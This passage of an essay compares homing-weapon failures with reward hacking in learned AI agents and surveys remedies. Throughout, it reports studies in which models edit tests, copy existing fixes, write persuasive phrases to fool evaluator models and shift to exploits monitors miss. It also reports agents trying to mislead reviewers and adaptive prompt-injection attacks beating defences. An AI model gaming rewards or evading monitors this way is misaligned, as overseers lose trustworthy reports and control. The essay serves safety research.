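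Dretske discussed a living example, sea bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets guide them downwards, away from oxygen that would harm them. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up into the oxygen. This can be described either as an error about where the oxygen is or as a correct response to the magnetic field.

Fodor tried to account for error by asking which response depends on the other. Horses make people think "cow" only because cows do, while cows would still prompt that thought if horses never did. This test does not help with the seeker, because its responses to aircraft and flares both depend on heat and neither depends on the other. The missile would still follow flares if every aircraft were cold, and it would still follow aircraft if nobody had invented flares.

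Dretske thought that a creature more plausibly represents the thing itself if it can detect that thing in several ways and learn new ways to detect it. Later heat-seekers, which checked colour, movement and shape, met the first condition better than the second.

None of these answers identifies a goal that is both inside the missile and possible for it to get wrong. The answers based on intention and selection allow for error by relying on facts about people and the past. This causes few problems for a weapon as long as people distinguish S, which predicts what the missile will follow, from T, which determines whether following it was a mistake.

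### What training leaves open

The problem is more serious with a learned agent, because nobody wrote down what it learned. If the agent acquired a goal its designers did not want, knowing what they intended is not enough to identify it. Its training history is not enough either, because training can favour several goals equally, as it did in CoinRun.

Researchers therefore have to look for the cause with the kind of test that Skinner's team gave its pigeons. If the right goal is among eight candidates, three well-chosen tests may be enough to identify it, because each test can rule out half of those that remain.

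### Machines without goals

A seeker may have no goal at all. Bedau's example is a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom from any side and after any push. Its behavior is persistent and plastic, but nobody thinks it seeks the bottom. Bedau argues that it is not enough to require a more complicated system, with at least two independent forces that restore it to its goal. Gravity and magnetism both pull a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet back to its resting point, but adding the magnet does not give the pendulum a goal. A seeker settling on a hot spot may differ from the pendulum only in being more elaborate.

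Another option is that a system has a goal only relative to somebody's interest in it. Bedau rejects this partly because undiscovered forms of life would have goals even if nobody took an interest in them. The objection is good for animals but weak for missiles, which exist only because people wanted them. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Nahas cites, accused cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out. On this view, a torpedo serves the purpose of the navy that fires it and has none of its own.

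The same objection applies to a learned agent. "It runs to the right" may describe an agent's behaviour just as accurately as "its goal is to reach the right-hand end". The second description is useful only if it predicts something the first does not, such as that the agent will find another route when the usual one is blocked.

Perry thought that talk of means and ends made sense only for behaviour roughly like that of an animal that tries different actions until one works and learns to use it. A seeker with fixed rules does not meet this standard, because it can search for a target again but cannot learn a new way to reach it. Some learned agents may meet it, and researchers could test this by blocking their usual route to see whether they learn another. Researchers can discover that an agent ignores coins without settling whether it meets Perry's standard.

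## Which remedies transfer, and where the comparison fails

When a homing weapon attacked the wrong thing, or seemed likely to, people could usually do something about it, but most fixes had drawbacks.

| Weapon | Intended class | Target definition | What else satisfied it | Repair or safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 torpedo | Allied escorts | Propeller noise, louder on one side | The U-boat that fired it | A straight run, then diving with engines stopped | No shots at nearby ships, and a poor view of the result |
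| T5 torpedo | Allied escorts | The same | Foxer noisemakers | A redesigned torpedo, the T11 | Unknown, as it never saw combat |
| Mark 24 torpedo | Enemy submarines | Propeller noise | Friendly ships | A ceiling at about 40 feet | No attacks on surfaced submarines |
| Early Sidewinder | Enemy aircraft | A small hot spot | The sun, hot ground, flares | Checks on colour, movement and shape | Some risk of rejecting real aircraft |
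| AIM-9P Sidewinder | Enemy aircraft | A hot spot unlike an American flare | Soviet flares | None on public record | Unknown |
| Practice Harpoon, 1988 | A target hulk | A large radar echo in the search area | An Indian freighter | Warnings and searches to keep the range empty | Relied on other ships' cooperation |
| HARM | Enemy gun radars | A transmission matching a library entry | A B-52's tail radar | Narrower entries would have excluded it | Would miss unrecorded enemy radars |
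| Patriot, 2003 | Iraqi missiles | A missile-like path and no IFF reply | A British Tornado | Batteries lost their authority to fire | No self-defence without permission |
| Soviet anti-tank dogs | German tanks | Probably a large object with space underneath | Soviet tanks | A ban on joint operations with Soviet tanks | Less help for armoured attacks |

The AIM-9P row depends on one officer's recollection, and no official report confirms the HARM row.

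Only some of these repairs changed the seeker. The others changed the crew's drill, kept other objects out of the way, or moved the decision to fire. Developers of AI agents also work on both the agent and its surroundings, and five of their remedies are fairly close to repairs made for the weapons.

### Several rewards instead of one

Heat-seekers became harder to fool when designers added measurements, and developers can similarly train a model on more than one reward. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes a successful test of this on two small models that answered medical questions. The models had learned to jump straight to an answer and to ignore the required format. A combined reward reduced both habits and kept accuracy good, but it didn't cover any others.

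A hot spot has to be both small and the right colour, so each condition added to a seeker makes S smaller. Rewards that developers add together work differently, because a high score on one can make up for a zero on another.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. They asked one model for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. When it was trained for correctness alone, it worked through the problem in 205 tokens (word fragments) and got the right answer, 4. When it was trained on the sum of both rewards, it gave the wrong answer, "1", in eight tokens.

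Suppose training gives a solution 1 point for being correct and 1 point for being short. A careful solution is always long and is right 60 per cent of the time, while a guess is always short and always wrong. The careful solution scores 0.6 on average and the guess scores 1, so training favours guessing. If brevity counts only when the answer is correct, the guess scores 0, and a short correct solution can still score 2.

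Li and colleagues tested a rule that rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. When the rewards for correctness and brevity were added together instead, one model solved 22 per cent of its problems in at least one of four attempts. Under the rule, it solved 58 per cent, and its responses were 44 per cent shorter than those of a model trained for correctness alone. Adding the rewards but giving brevity less weight was unreliable, because a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

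Developers can also ask several judges the same question. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics without giving it the answers. Its reward was the probability an evaluating model assigned to "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had started to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

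Using four evaluators instead of one did not prevent the collapse, because the model found phrases that most of them accepted. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. Averaging many reward models removes their independent errors, but the trained model still converges on whatever bias they share. Skinner's three pigeons had the same weakness when they voted on which ship to steer towards. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 1 per cent of the problems did largely prevent the collapse.

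### Limits on what an agent can reach

The Mark 24's depth ceiling worked without improving the torpedo's ability to recognise a submarine. Developers similarly restrict the files an agent can open or the actions it can take.

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in training found existing solutions to their programming tasks. One used a standard command to retrieve the official fix from a project's saved history. Another copied the missing code from a folder left over from an earlier build. The developers deleted the history and the spare copies, and restored the test files before scoring so that a model's edits to them would not count.

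Gates can also hinder legitimate work. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests in ImpossibleBench, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary version of the tasks. Letting them read the tests but not edit them restored their performance. Read-only access worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop other ways of cheating.

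A gate also doesn't prevent bad behaviour within the limits it sets. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit its reward. For example, a cleaning robot that must stay indoors can still hide the rubbish under a bed.

Developers also use gates against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Software outside the model can check each action against fixed rules and block, for example, a payment to an unknown account. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing such checks against an attacker who knows the rules. It reports a first run of the test but leaves open whether the checks would hold in general.

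### Penalties for known exploits

The AIM-9P reportedly rejected American flares and followed Soviet ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a language model. The model had to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, using each number once. It also had to return the small program that checked its answer, so it could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, removing the rule about using each number once, or substituting an easier problem.

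The researchers built a monitor that detected only the first method. Without intervention, the model used that method in most of its attempts. When the researchers penalised that method, the model stopped using it but removed the rule about repeated numbers in about 26 per cent of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

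In a simpler test, a small model earned a bonus for using words such as "actually" and "indeed" when it named the colour of an object. The monitor could not detect "indeed". When training penalised the other words, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently.

Adding rules does not necessarily stop a model from exploiting loopholes. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained models in 72 simulated settings with written regulations. For 32 of these, they used real regulations with loophole-closing amendments removed. The model was not told to look for loopholes, but it found strategies matching about 61 per cent of the missing amendments. Whenever it found a loophole, the researchers' system added a rule against it. The new rules pushed the model towards subtler loopholes, because they often blocked one version of a strategy and left the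 underlying weakness in place. Another language model judged the outcomes, so the strategies might not work in real institutions.

Ward and colleagues also tried a remedy that worked. They added two new sets of parameters to the network. When the monitor flagged an attempt, training changed only the second set; otherwise it changed both. After training they deleted the second set, and cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the task where it could not cheat, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

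The monitor in this method never lowers the reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding detection. The other two ways of cheating never became common, probably because the first still earned reward. A monitor that missed the exploit the model used most would be a harder test of the method. No seeker in the record had a comparable repair, since engineers could not let a missile learn to follow flares and then remove the part that had learned it.

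### Testers who adapt

A fixed set of tests has the same limitation as a store of American flares. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks adapted to each defence. Some defences that stopped nearly all the fixed attacks let through up to half of the adapted ones. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, because the researchers tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adapted attacks on a subset of 40 vulnerable ones.

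Adaptive tests can also change which defence looks best. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two ways of training models to resist prompt injection. On one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the method that did better on fixed tests let through 57.4 per cent of attacks from an attacker trained against it, while the other let through 37 per cent.

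The tester can be another AI agent. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that searched the model's training environments for exploits. It found many that the developers had not seen in training and that their earlier cleanup had missed. They closed these and ran the agent again, repeating this until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

Testing with a hack agent comes closer to the real adversary than the AIM-9P's tests did, because an agent looking for exploits and an agent in training can do much the same things. But the hack agent is still only one opponent. A more capable model might find exploits it missed, and the developers would then have to repeat the process.

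### Asking a person

Patriot crews who approved a shot relied on a symbol the computer had chosen. People who approve an AI agent's work have a similar problem because they rely on the agent or a monitor to flag what needs their attention.

Letting models hand a task to a person, which had sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating in ImpossibleBench, also cut o3's cheating rate from 49 to 12 per cent on the same tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. This remedy does little for a model that carries on without asking for help.

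A monitor can refer cases to a person without waiting for the agent to do so. Zhong and colleagues found that language models used as monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on short programming problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on larger repairs. If 50 of 1,000 repairs involve cheating and the monitor catches 60 per cent of those, the other 20 never reach a reviewer.

### Guessing what the designers meant

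A seeker applies its target definition literally, even in conditions its designers never considered. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which an agent treats its stated reward as evidence of what the designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. Suppose a robot's designers reward it for staying on dirt paths and off the grass, and never think about lava. If the robot later encounters lava, it can reason that the stated reward contains no information about lava, and cautiously avoid it.

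Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, develop a related idea. They assume only that the stated and intended rewards have a correlation of r when the agent follows some known, ordinary behaviour. They then train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst intended reward that fits this assumption. Let G be the agent's gain in stated reward over the ordinary behaviour, in standard deviations, and let D measure how different its behaviour has become. The intended reward then improves by at least:

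rG − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

If r is 0.6, G is 2 and D is 5, the guaranteed improvement is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If D is 13 and G is still 2, the same calculation gives 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, so the intended reward could have fallen. An agent that reaches a high score through very unfamiliar behavior therefore deserves less trust than one that reaches the same score through familiar behavior.

The method did better in the worst case than an earlier method on simulated tasks, including traffic and epidemic tasks. However, designers cannot measure r without knowing the intended reward, so the researchers had to try several values.

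Singha's method instead reduces a reward wherever several estimates of its value, or several people's ratings, disagree. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in small simulated tasks with simulated raters. Singha assumes that rewards are most wrong where disagreement is greatest, so the method would not help with a mistake that all the estimates or raters share.

### Repairs for ten measured failures

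The AIM-9P and the numbers game suggest that a repair fitted to known failures may not work on others. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence to the contrary. It covers ten failures in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. Each agent proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks for that failure. The score was a geometric mean, which drops to zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark, so an agent could not make up for failing one benchmark by doing very well on another. For example, if a method closed 50 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of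 it on a third, the ordinary average would be 33 per cent, but the geometric mean would be zero.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly worked in open-ended conversations with an auditing model. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on each of the seven failures the humans worked on. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

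A repair fitted to known examples can work on unfamiliar ones. The variety of the examples seems to matter, because methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. Similarly, seeker engineers who have flares from several countries have a better chance of writing a rule that works on another country's flares.

But the unseen benchmarks measured the same ten failures as the others. This is like testing a seeker on new flares but never on the sun. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no benchmark. They suggest training a model to predict, from earlier generations of AI systems, which failures will appear in the next.

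A repair could even cause an unmeasured failure. Chen and colleagues note that reducing one failure can make another worse. When they used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten failures they measured, but this check could not detect harm outside those ten. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on their audit, close to the released model's 72 per cent.

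*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made a system safe. The August study does not refute this, because its agents worked on problems where a benchmark could measure their success.

### An agent searches and a seeker does not

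Most of the seeker failures needed an opponent or a bystander, such as an enemy with flares or a passing freighter. The *Maco-RL* models found and used the saved repairs without anyone tempting them, because doing so earned reward. An environment with no opponent or bystander may therefore still contain exploits for an agent that searches, whereas a test range with no decoys is safe for a heat-seeker.

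An agent also changes the world to raise its score, whereas a seeker selects from the objects in front of it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* explains a theorem that applies when resources are limited and everything people value uses some of them. In that case, an agent that fully maximizes a score covering only part of what people value will drive the rest to its lowest possible level, because everything left out uses resources that could raise the score.

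In Neth's example, people value happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the total value is x + y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. An agent that maximizes only x ends with y at 0 and x at about 4.25. The total value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both started at 3, but rises slightly, from 4, if both started at 2. Optimizing the wrong thing therefore does the most harm when the unmeasured things were already in good condition.

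A seeker that cannot measure a ship's nationality does not change that nationality, but a learned agent may sacrifice whatever its score does not measure. Adding a second measurement to the score protects only what that measurement covers.

The definitions also differ in whether people can read them. An engineer could look at a T5's circuit and work out which sounds would turn the rudder. With a trained agent, even a perfectly written reward would not determine what the agent does. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives three reasons. The network may be unable to represent the best behaviour, the training data are only a sample of the situations the agent will meet, and training usually stops before it finds the best solution available.

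Researchers therefore have to infer what an agent has learned. *IR³* (2026) estimates a reward that would explain a trained model's answers, then separates the part that reflects good answers from the part that reflects exploits, so that developers can penalise the latter. Several rewards may explain the same answers, however, just as more than one goal fitted the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training. The difference between weapons and agents also has exceptions, because the pigeons and the image classifiers had learned definitions too.

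A seeker cannot detect that it is being tested, but the agents in the August study could read the rules that reviewers would apply and plan around them. Chen and colleagues' monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. In ten it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer, with some overlap between the groups. One agent planned to emphasise in its description that its training examples were "genuinely generic". None of these attempts became a reported result, but the count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected.

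### Does the comparison mislead?

A critic could say that the comparison is too easy to make. A vending machine that accepts a foreign coin also has something in S that is not in T, and so does a spam filter that deletes a wedding invitation. If almost any mistake fits the pattern, we learn little about torpedoes or language models by finding it in both.

The critic could add that the comparison makes the AI problem look more manageable than it is. A missile that follows a flare is destroyed, and engineers can take their time examining an identical one. An agent that learns an exploit can use it thousands of times, and if penalized may learn another that its monitors miss. Flare and missile designers could take years over each step, but an agent in training can try a new exploit within hours, and a capable one may also try to evade the people studying it. On this view, the lessons from weapons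 apply to the easier half of the problem, and people who rely on them may neglect the harder half.

The record of homing weapons contains almost nothing about controlling a system that works against its controls, and a developer should not expect a depth ceiling or a rejection rule to be enough to control one. The comparison also does not show how likely a capable agent is to become such a system.

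The gap between S and T can still do harm when nothing intelligent is exploiting it. Nobody deceived the Harpoon that hit the Indian freighter, and the missile could not plan. AI agents can fail in the same way. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which describes a way to plant detectable exploits in test environments, warns that a less capable model may trigger one by accident. A developer who looks only for signs of deliberate exploitation would miss such accidents.

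Unintentional errors can also pass a bad test. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts to repair software, from data used to train a model. In 19.4 per cent of them, the repair passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct one in a case that the bug report had described. Some of these may have been deliberate exploits, but an ordinary programming error would have passed just as easily, and training on it would have taught the model that the error was correct. The audit's checks on this kind of training data cost less than $50 in AI model fees.
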